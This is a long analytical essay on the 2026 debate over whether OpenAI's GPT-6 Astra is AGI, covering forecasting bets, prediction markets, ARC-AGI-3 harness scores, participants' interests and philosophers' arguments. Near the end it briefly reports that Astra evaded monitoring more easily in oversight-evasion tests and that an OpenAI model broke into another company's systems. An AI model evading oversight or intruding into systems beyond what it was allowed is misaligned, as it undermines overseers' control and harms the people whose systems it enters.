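Investors can also understand Anthropic's dramatic risk warnings without deciding whether any system is AGI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Anthropic warns that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, and that AI systems might cause harm at scale without human involvement. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also mentions "catastrophic or existential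 risks to humanity".

These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because disclosing a risk helps protect a company from investors who later complain about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the dangers down to sound normal. Mowshowitz also describes the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, which is as ambitious as most promises about AGI.

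Other companies have used "AGI" to describe a goal. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the first two pure-play AI companies to go public. Zhipu told investors that it was founded to pursue AGI, which a company can do for decades without falsely claiming to have it.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, and in October 2026 observers expected it to do so in 2027. When it does, its lawyers will have to decide whether to include a claim like Brockman's in a document that investors can sue over.

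### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote down a criterion together on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks fall into three levels of difficulty:

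- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

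The threshold of eight makes the bet harder for AI than it looks. Only seven tasks don't involve the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, so Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of these three, which hardly any human can do. A reader who commented on the bet objected that these three tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. But Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which made the bet easier.

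At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, based on 54 forecasts. If that was right, his expected loss was about $16,000. But both men pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result only affects which charities get the money. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet.

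The bet is still open, and several of Astra's results are relevant to it. Learning the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 resembles the task of learning a new video game. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the mathematical task, although Marcus and Brundage later suggested a test with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, in which a system must succeed on all 20.

The bet may depend on whether the Navier–Stokes proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a proof can be brilliant without changing how anyone thinks, but this one would have made any human mathematician famous. OpenAI also used two different models to find and formalise the proof. The bet rules out ten completely separate systems, but doesn't clearly rule out two related ones.

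Marcus and Brundage expected problems like this and gave broad discretion to a panel of judges, whom they would choose together. If nobody has tried a task, such as writing an obituary, the judges must still decide whether AI could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

The AGI Society notes that when Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied by citing the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Marcus had published the tasks before Astra existed, so he was not changing his standard in response to it. But he and Brundage had agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would show its absence, and nearly everyone reading the bet would complete fewer than eight.

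### Forecasts of general AI

Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system has to pass several tests, including the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize chatbot contest. It also has to learn a notoriously difficult Atari game.

Metaculus's median forecast for the easier of its two AGI questions moved from 23 June 2028 in June 2026 to 3 September 2027 in July, more than nine months earlier. The median for the harder question, about "general" AI, was November 2030. Forecasters evidently thought progress was fast, but the easier question had become rather odd, because only its Atari criterion remained to be met, according to a February 2026 remark by Ethan Mollick reported by Blockchain News.

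The SAT condition was sensible but has become hard to apply. It requires the system to reach the 75th percentile after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. Like Chollet, whoever wrote it wanted to stop developers from getting a high score by training on large amounts of practice material. But companies now train their models on much of the public internet, which presumably contains far more than ten SAT exams. A judge who applied the condition strictly could therefore reject a model with a perfect score, and accepting that model would mean ignoring a condition that forecasters had been relying on.

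Some forecasters may also respond to the general idea of AGI instead of the listed conditions, in which case the median would not be a forecast of either. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is an attempt to measure the difference, and a handful of traders have put the chance that the harder Metaculus question is too weak at 76%. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the question's conditions AGI, so it checks detailed criteria against one person's sense of the word.

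### Whether Brockman announced AGI

A contract on Polymarket, a prediction market, pays out if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by 31 December 2026. The contract requires no test of the machine. The main evidence is official statements from OpenAI or its representative, though a consensus of credible reporting also counts.

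In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed "yes" at 12%. People had traded only about $78,000, so the price reflected few people's opinions.

Brockman's words in September came close to meeting the rule. Besides speaking of "the AGI era", he said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. He added: "For me personally, I do think we're there." A trader would have to check each part of the rule:

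- **The speaker.** The president of OpenAI is surely an official representative.
- **The date.** He spoke well before the deadline.
- **The meaning of AGI.** The rule doesn't define it, so Brockman didn't need to either.
- **The achievement.** "We're there" sounds like a claim that OpenAI has created AGI, but "potentially" leaves some doubt about whether Astra is the system.
- **The announcement.** "For me personally" is the biggest obstacle. Brockman was giving his own opinion, and the rule asks for an announcement.

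On these words alone, "no" is the better answer, because an executive announcing AGI on behalf of the company would have no reason to add "for me personally". Someone holding "yes" shares could fairly reply that the rule accepts a statement from an official representative and doesn't require a press release.

If traders disagree, the decision goes to UMA, a system in which approved people propose an outcome and holders of a digital token vote on challenges. ClearMarket notes that the rule has no tie-break for conflicting sources. So a price rise after Brockman spoke would show that traders expected the voters to accept his words, even if nobody had changed their mind about Astra.

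Solflare's contract *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has the same weakness, because it resolves on OpenAI's own announcement rather than on the achievement. In April 2026 its prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These figures imply about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 to 2029, if none had come before. Traders seem to have thought an announcement was about equally likely in any of those years, with no particular breakthrough in mind.

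People can reasonably expect OpenAI to announce AGI long before they expect AGI itself. The Information reported that traders on Polymarket and Kalshi saw an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold thought AGI was as likely to come after 2036 as before. The same article describes companies trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An OpenAI employee could make money on the announcement contracts just by knowing what the company planned to say.

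### When the criterion replaces the question

All of these criteria can give an answer that most people would reject. The examples below are invented.

| Criterion | How it could be met without general intelligence | How it could go unmet despite general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Contract of 2019 | Machines beat people at most jobs but can't learn a new one. | A system equals people at every job but beats them at few. |
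| Expert panel | The members choose a very low bar. | OpenAI never asks the panel to meet. |
| Ten tasks | A system does eight with heavy tailoring and is hopeless at everything else. | A system does whatever a typical adult can, but writes no great books. |
| Metaculus's weaker question | A chatbot with a good persona learns one Atari game. | The system has seen eleven SAT exams. |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI to attract investors. | OpenAI says nothing in order to avoid regulators. |

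Giving judges more discretion lets their decision follow more closely what people care about, but makes it harder to predict. Marcus and Brundage's judges can reject a system tailored to each task. Polymarket's voters have much less freedom, because traders have paid for contracts with a particular wording. The expert panel seems to have had the most freedom, and nobody outside the companies could have predicted its verdict.

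Criteria set in advance would be more useful if the people who write them also said what they would conclude from each outcome. Marcus and Brundage did this for success but not for failure. If they had also agreed on what it would mean for AI to manage exactly seven tasks, the result could not only determine which charity gets the money but also show whether either of them had changed his mind.

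## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra and what each side stood to gain

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its agreement with Microsoft no longer required anyone to decide whether the company had reached AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he thought it had. Because no panel had to rule on the claim, everyone who replied could choose their own definition of AGI, and nearly all of them stood to gain or lose from the answer.

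### What OpenAI and Nvidia said

Brockman hedged his claim about AGI a good deal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports his view that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once expected, and that calling Astra the first AGI was "reasonable". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler relates. His claim is very hard to refute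 because it covers three models and lets each listener set the threshold.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been less enthusiastic about the term two days earlier, in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September. Information Age reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saw no significance in declaring it. But he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". About a week before the launch, he had told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, mentions this alongside an estimate by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, that the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

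Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the most direct claim when he wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". His claim in March had been only about building a billion-dollar company, and he added that the company needn't stay that valuable. On 26 August, an analyst asked him whether AGI would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. He replied that AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless", according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

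The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Lochmiller had called the town where it stands "the birthplace of AGI". In his post, Huang credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and said 400,000 more were coming. Earlier the same day, OpenAI had published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "extreme caution" and expected AI companies to start slowing down voluntarily.

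### The replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and pointed to the ten tasks from his own bet with Miles Brundage.

The AGI Society agreed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid for. For some tests, such as Turing's, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, so part of the dispute was about experiments that nobody had run on Astra.

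Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is clear, but it relies on a demanding definition of AGI. Some definitions require only that a system match the median adult in each broad area of thinking, and a system could do that while still failing a few tasks that are easy for a child.

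Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to how AGI is defined. OpenAI has described it both as outperforming humans at economically valuable work and as being "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked why economic value should define intelligence, and which humans AGI must be smarter than. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But if nobody can measure AGI, we can't tell whether Astra has achieved it, so her argument is a better reason to doubt Brockman's confidence than to deny that Astra is AGI.

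### How one test gave two scores

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation first tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. To do well, a system must learn a game in few actions as well as finish it.

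A language model plays by answering a series of requests. It loses its private reasoning after each answer unless the surrounding software saves it, and the two harnesses save different things:

- **The standard harness** keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write for itself. Every company's model gets the same simple interface.
- **The provider adapter** also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. It uses features that OpenAI built for its own models.

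Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Memory seems to explain most of the difference. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score with the standard harness. On the games Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), probably because without the adapter Astra was working out again what it had already understood.

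With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at the "none" setting and only 17.5% at "low", which suggests that note-taking was the weak point. Perhaps when it could do little hidden reasoning, it wrote more of its thinking in visible notes, which were kept.

People who prefer the 62.7% score can argue that only the method behind it compares different companies' models fairly. They can also argue that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence. ARC Prize takes this view and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

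People who prefer the 99.9% figure can reply that the human players kept their memories between moves. Someone who forgot every thought after each move and had only a notepad would play badly too. According to a footnote on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the setup changes two settings to match real use better and does not target the test. Any developer can use the same features.

Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human test. The standard one removes a memory people had and adds notes they didn't have. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the standard harness for comparing it with other models. Whether the 99.9% belongs to Astra depends on whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model with its memory software. Running the same test again can't settle that question, as in the experimenters' regress.

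Many reports, though, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Sol had used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. It adds that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, a rival model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently, but if a near-perfect score with a helpful harness were enough for AGI, Astra might not have been the first model to qualify.

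The test provides little evidence of how Astra performs outside such games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and Walsh says they measure only one part of general intelligence.

### Near-perfect mathematics and unreliable office work

The launch page has results from many other tests. The table below sets some of them beside the two ARC scores.

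| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | 99.9% | – | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench (workplace automation) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |

Believers can point out that Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, while doubters can point out that it still failed most of the test. Which benchmark shows the larger improvement also depends on how it is measured. Astra gained more percentage points over Sol on AutomationBench (23) than on FrontierMath (15), but its failure rate was only about a quarter lower than Sol's on AutomationBench and more than four-fifths lower on FrontierMath.

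Astra's weakest result in the table is its 41.4% on AutomationBench, whichever harness it uses for the games. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary office workers would do on the same tasks.

OpenAI published these figures and had the most to gain from them. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared saved copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five results after publication. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's hallucination rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. A few changes favoured Anthropic, but most favoured OpenAI.

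Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until its score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift just before a launch because companies are still adjusting the model and the harness.

ARC Prize's results help explain one of the shifts. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score with the adapter at the highest effort setting. The published page gives 99.9%, its best score at any setting. Choosing the best of six runs inflates a model's score, but only slightly here, since the worst run scored 96.7%. Choosing the adapter over the standard harness added 37 points.

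### Criteria written before the launch

Huang and Brockman did not specify a test in advance, but some of the people who judged Astra had already published criteria, and they reached different conclusions.

The research firm Forrester concludes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra has only just reached the first stage of AGI, which it calls "competent" AGI. Its analysts accuse critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. In August 2025, Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different fields by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and it expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030.

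Writing the criteria down early was good practice, but the criteria set a low bar. The first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester's article describes Astra writing its own software libraries in the run that scored 62.7%, but ARC Prize observed this in a separate experiment, with a third harness that let Astra run code.

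ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had already warned about perfect scores when it launched ARC-AGI-3, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its earlier position. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Marcus's ten tasks were also older than Astra. But Forrester notes that Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and co-workers too. He therefore had two published criteria to choose from when he replied to Huang. Forrester thinks Marcus chose the harder one, which is plausible, since some of the ten tasks are beyond nearly all humans. Someone with several old criteria can still choose between them after seeing the result, unless they said beforehand which one takes priority.

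### Who could gain or lose

The table below lists the main participants. The last column gives interests that follow from each person's position, which are not evidence of a motive.

| Who | Role | Definition used | Evidence treated as decisive | Possible gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Model maker | None fixed; listeners may choose | Astra's ability to use a computer | Publicity before OpenAI sells shares to the public; embarrassment if Astra disappoints |
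| Sam Altman | Model maker | None; calls the term poorly defined | Steady progress towards superintelligence | The same publicity; less risk if he claims less |
| Jensen Huang | Chip seller | In March, building a $1 billion company; in September, none | The release of Astra | Chip sales and the value of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI |
| Chase Lochmiller | Data-centre builder | None | Astra's training at his site | Easier borrowing and new customers |
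| Masayoshi Son of SoftBank | Investor | None given; earlier forecast AGI by 2030 | None given | The value of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI |
| ARC Prize | Test maker | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Performance on unfamiliar tasks | Attention from AI companies; less need for new tests once AGI arrives |
| Gary Marcus | Professional critic | Ten tasks, of which AI must do eight | Success on those tasks | His reputation for doubting current methods |
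| Jakub Pachocki | Safety advocate inside OpenAI | His argument doesn't depend on one | Progress in aligning and monitoring AI | More influence for safety research; slower growth for his employer |
| Toby Walsh | Academic | Matching all human cognitive abilities | Simple tasks that a child can do | Standing as an independent expert |
| Rebecca Johnson | Academic | None is stable enough | A valid measure, which doesn't exist yet | Demand for research on evaluation |
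| AGI Society | Scholarly society | Compares several | Results on many proposed tests | Authority over the term in its name |
| Forrester | Business analysts | Learning, collaborating and building tools | Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 | Clients who need advice on new plans |

Everyone in the table has an interest, so having one can't explain who believes the claim and who doubts it. But the interests differ greatly in size. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in quarterly revenue from data centres, out of $96.2 billion in total, while an academic who turns out to be wrong about Astra loses some standing.

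Some of these interests also conflict. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025. ARC Prize therefore has a reason to please these companies and another to keep finding that machines fall short. It called Astra a "major milestone" but declined to call it AGI, which suits both interests, though an honest organisation with the same results and definition would have said the same.

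The interests of safety advocates are just as unclear. Advocates gain influence if people believe AI is already very powerful, but may lose it if people decide that AGI has arrived and nothing terrible happened.

### Whether Huang's claim paid

TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang "sounds like he's just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". However, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after his post, while SoftBank rose by 2% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were responding to Astra itself, because CoreWeave and SoftBank depend on OpenAI's success more than Nvidia does. In March, Nvidia's shares had also fallen by 0.3% after Huang's earlier claim.

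A day's share price is poor evidence of the effect or the motive, since Huang may care about sales years from now. But he didn't obviously need the publicity. On the August call he said demand was growing by about 100% a year and Nvidia had enough supply for growth of about 70%. A company that can't fill its orders gains little immediately from more demand, although excitement about AI might help it keep prices high.

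Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is also a much smaller interest than its future chip sales. The Next Web puts Nvidia's February investment at $30 billion. If the claim raised the value of that stake by 10%, Nvidia would gain $3 billion, which is less than 0.1% of a company worth more than $4 trillion.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a bad measure of AGI and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better one. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates.

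Higher real interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits. At 2%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth about $82 today. At 10%, it is worth about $39. Nvidia's expected profits would have to more than double to offset that drop, so believing Huang could lead investors to sell its shares.

Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Halperin also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Investors apparently didn't expect an economic explosion. This is evidence about growth, and someone could consistently think that Astra is AGI and that companies will take decades to use it well. Halperin is not a neutral judge either, having co-written a well-known 2023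 analysis arguing that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades.

### OpenAI before and after the clause

If money determines what people say about AGI, their statements should change when their financial stakes do. OpenAI's stakes changed on 27 April 2026, when the AGI clause ended. Four months later, Brockman spoke of the "AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he volunteered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. The clause may well have made executives more careful about using the term.

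However, the old agreement also gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI, because a verified claim would have ended its payments to Microsoft. A financial motive could explain why OpenAI kept quiet to avoid a fight with Microsoft and then spoke up once the fight was no longer possible. But it could equally have explained an early declaration meant to end the payments, so OpenAI's actual choice isn't evidence that money motivated it.

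The technology also changed. OpenAI had a new model in September, and its score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 7.8% to 62.7%. In late August, four months after the clause was removed, Altman was still saying that the company was not quite there, so removing the clause wasn't enough to make him claim AGI. Huxiu's commentator declines to infer a motive from the same sequence of events, because companies change contract terms for many reasons.

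Brockman may have chosen a convenient definition of AGI. The Next Web says that he used "generally smarter than humans", which suits Astra better than the charter's economic definition, given the model's 41.4% score on AutomationBench. But the AGI Society found no particular definition in his remarks. Altman had also used the phrase in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, while the clause was in force, so OpenAI didn't coin it for this claim.

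What Huang stood to gain, by contrast, stayed much the same while his statements changed. Nvidia had held its $30 billion stake since February, but he made a narrow claim in March, called such milestones senseless in August and announced AGI without qualification in September. Astra's release may have changed his mind, or he may have adapted to his audience. On the earnings call he was speaking to investors, who can sue over misleading statements, while on X he was congratulating a customer.

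In August, an analyst asked Huang to treat AGI as a reason for higher demand, which gave him an ideal opportunity to impress investors by embracing the word. He brushed it aside and predicted higher demand because of AI agents that run all day. In September, he embraced the word. His interest in selling chips can't explain the change, because both positions served that interest.

### Colleagues who gave different answers

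Altman, Brockman, Chen and Pachocki all help run OpenAI and share its interest in raising money, though their personal holdings may differ. Within about ten days, one said "not quite", another said 80%, a third said "we're there", and the fourth asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI's launch page listed test results, and its official account on X did not use the term AGI.

Their disagreement was smaller than the headlines suggested, since "sort of" and "I think we're there" are close, especially from two people who both call the concept vague. Still, they gave different answers despite sharing an interest, so that interest alone can't have determined what they said.

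The mixed statements may have served OpenAI well, because Brockman got the headlines while the company avoided a commitment. The disagreement alone is not evidence that the company planned it, though an internal message asking executives to take different positions would be.

Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI and was also preparing to sell shares, and its Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's own results. If model makers claim AGI because it helps them sell, we would expect a similar claim from Anthropic. But Huxiu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term because it sounds too much like science fiction, and instead speaks of "powerful AI", which he expected by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic may attract investors in a different way, but then the desire for investment doesn't explain why OpenAI uses the word and Anthropic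 doesn't.

Doubters in similar jobs also gave different reasons. Walsh expects Astra to fail simple tasks, so good enough results could prove him wrong. Johnson thinks no existing results could settle the matter. A shared wish to protect the standing of academics would not, alone, explain why they chose such different arguments. Walsh even agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, then added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

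### Statements that cost the speaker something

Pachocki's essay is the clearest case of someone speaking against an employer's commercial interest. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and in July he had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. On launch day OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in tests where it was told to evade oversight. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called this decline in monitorability serious.

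Such warnings can also advertise a product, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, and a slowdown would suit a company that is ahead. These motives don't explain as easily why OpenAI would hold back its own work. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman says that OpenAI slowed parts of its research and delayed a major training run after one of its models broke into another company's systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. These decisions suggest that OpenAI's leaders believe their warnings. They don't show that anyone there believes Astra is AGI, because a model can be dangerous without being general.

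ARC Prize acknowledged an error that bears more directly on AGI. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had predicted that machines would need many more actions than people even when they solved the games. Astra used about half as many as the human baseline, and ARC Prize published the comparison. An organisation that cared only about keeping AGI out of reach could have emphasised the 62.7% and left the comparison out.

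Halperin conceded that current models are "astounding" but denied that they are AGI. GPT-5.6 had moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Marcus could make a more informative concession by saying which of his ten tasks Astra has already done. Brockman could do the same by naming an ordinary task that an AGI should be able to do but Astra still can't.

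### From an interest to a cause

To show that an interest caused a claim, we need reason to think the speaker would have said something else without it. Huang might have said the same thing even with nothing to gain, simply because Astra impressed him. Marcus's reputation may make him reluctant to accept that AGI has been achieved, but he built it by arguing for years that making models bigger was unlikely to produce AGI, as he reminds readers in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025).

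Researchers could study the effect of the clause by comparing OpenAI with companies that never had one. They would collect executives' public remarks about AGI from before and after April 2026, hide the names and dates, and have readers mark each remark in which the speaker says AGI exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of marked remarks rose from 5% to 35% at OpenAI and from 5% to 25% at its rivals. The rivals' 20-point rise would reflect better models and a change of mood across the industry. OpenAI's extra 10 points could be due to the end of the clause.

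They could also be due to Astra, if OpenAI's executives were praising their own new model. The researchers could reduce this problem by counting only remarks made between the end of April and the end of August, before Astra came out. Few executives discuss AGI in public, so one who does so often could account for the whole difference.

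## Disputes among philosophers, cognitive scientists and mathematicians

The executives who announced AGI in 2026 sell AI or the chips it runs on. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and mathematicians argued about AI just as fiercely that year, although most of them had little money at stake. Their disputes help show how much disagreement would remain if nobody had a financial interest in the answer.

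### A claim in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that the language models of the time were already AGI.

They began with a common informal definition, on which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to an article for UC San Diego by Erika Johnson, they held that such a system needn't be perfect, master every subject, think as humans do or surpass human ability. No individual person is perfect or masters every subject, so a definition that required either would exclude people too.

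Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer their intelligence from what they say and which problems they solve.
2. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
3. Language models hold adequate conversations, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
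4. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
5. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what the models do.

Chen and colleagues also described a superhuman tier of evidence, including revolutionary scientific discoveries. They didn't require it, because hardly any human could supply it.

The last step needs the most support, because a model's answers may be as good as an expert's for some reason other than general intelligence, such as training on very similar questions. Most of the replies either offered such an explanation or rejected the definition.

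### Evidence or concept

Chen and colleagues answered ten objections. The table gives their main replies and what each disagreement seems to be about.

| Objection | Reply | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Models only recombine text they have seen. | They also solve new problems. | Evidence |
| They have no model of the world. | They need only be able to say what would happen if things were different. | Both |
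| They have no body. | People would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent. | Concept |
| They set no goals of their own. | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. | Concept |
| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. | Concept |
| They confidently state falsehoods. | People have false memories and biases too. | Both |
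| They aren't reliable or profitable enough. | Profit may result from intelligence but doesn't define it. | Concept |
| Their intelligence is alien. | The human mind is only one possible kind. | Concept |

More testing could settle whether models cope with new problems and how often they state falsehoods, but not whether a general intelligence needs a body or goals of its own.

Philosophers commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quickly found weak points in Chen and colleagues' replies. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse people who demand human bodily skills of bias towards humans. They could answer that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are. Will Conner pointed out that an alien communicating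 by radio might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. He also found the reply about goals too quick, because if general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change, an oracle that only answers questions doesn't have it.

The reply about the chess master conflicts with François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. For Chollet, the player who needed only a year is more intelligent, even if both now play equally well. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen and colleagues add that the comparison with children is unfair because a child's preparation includes "billions of years of evolutionary 'pre-training'". That makes the human record less impressive but leaves open whether efficiency matters.

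The dispute over falsehoods is easier to test. A commenter on Daily Nous wrote that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their answers might be wrong, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers could ask professors and models the same questions, have both rate their confidence in each answer, and compare the ratings with the errors. The objection would fail if the models' ratings predicted their errors as well as the professors' ratings did.

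### Benchmarks and new situations

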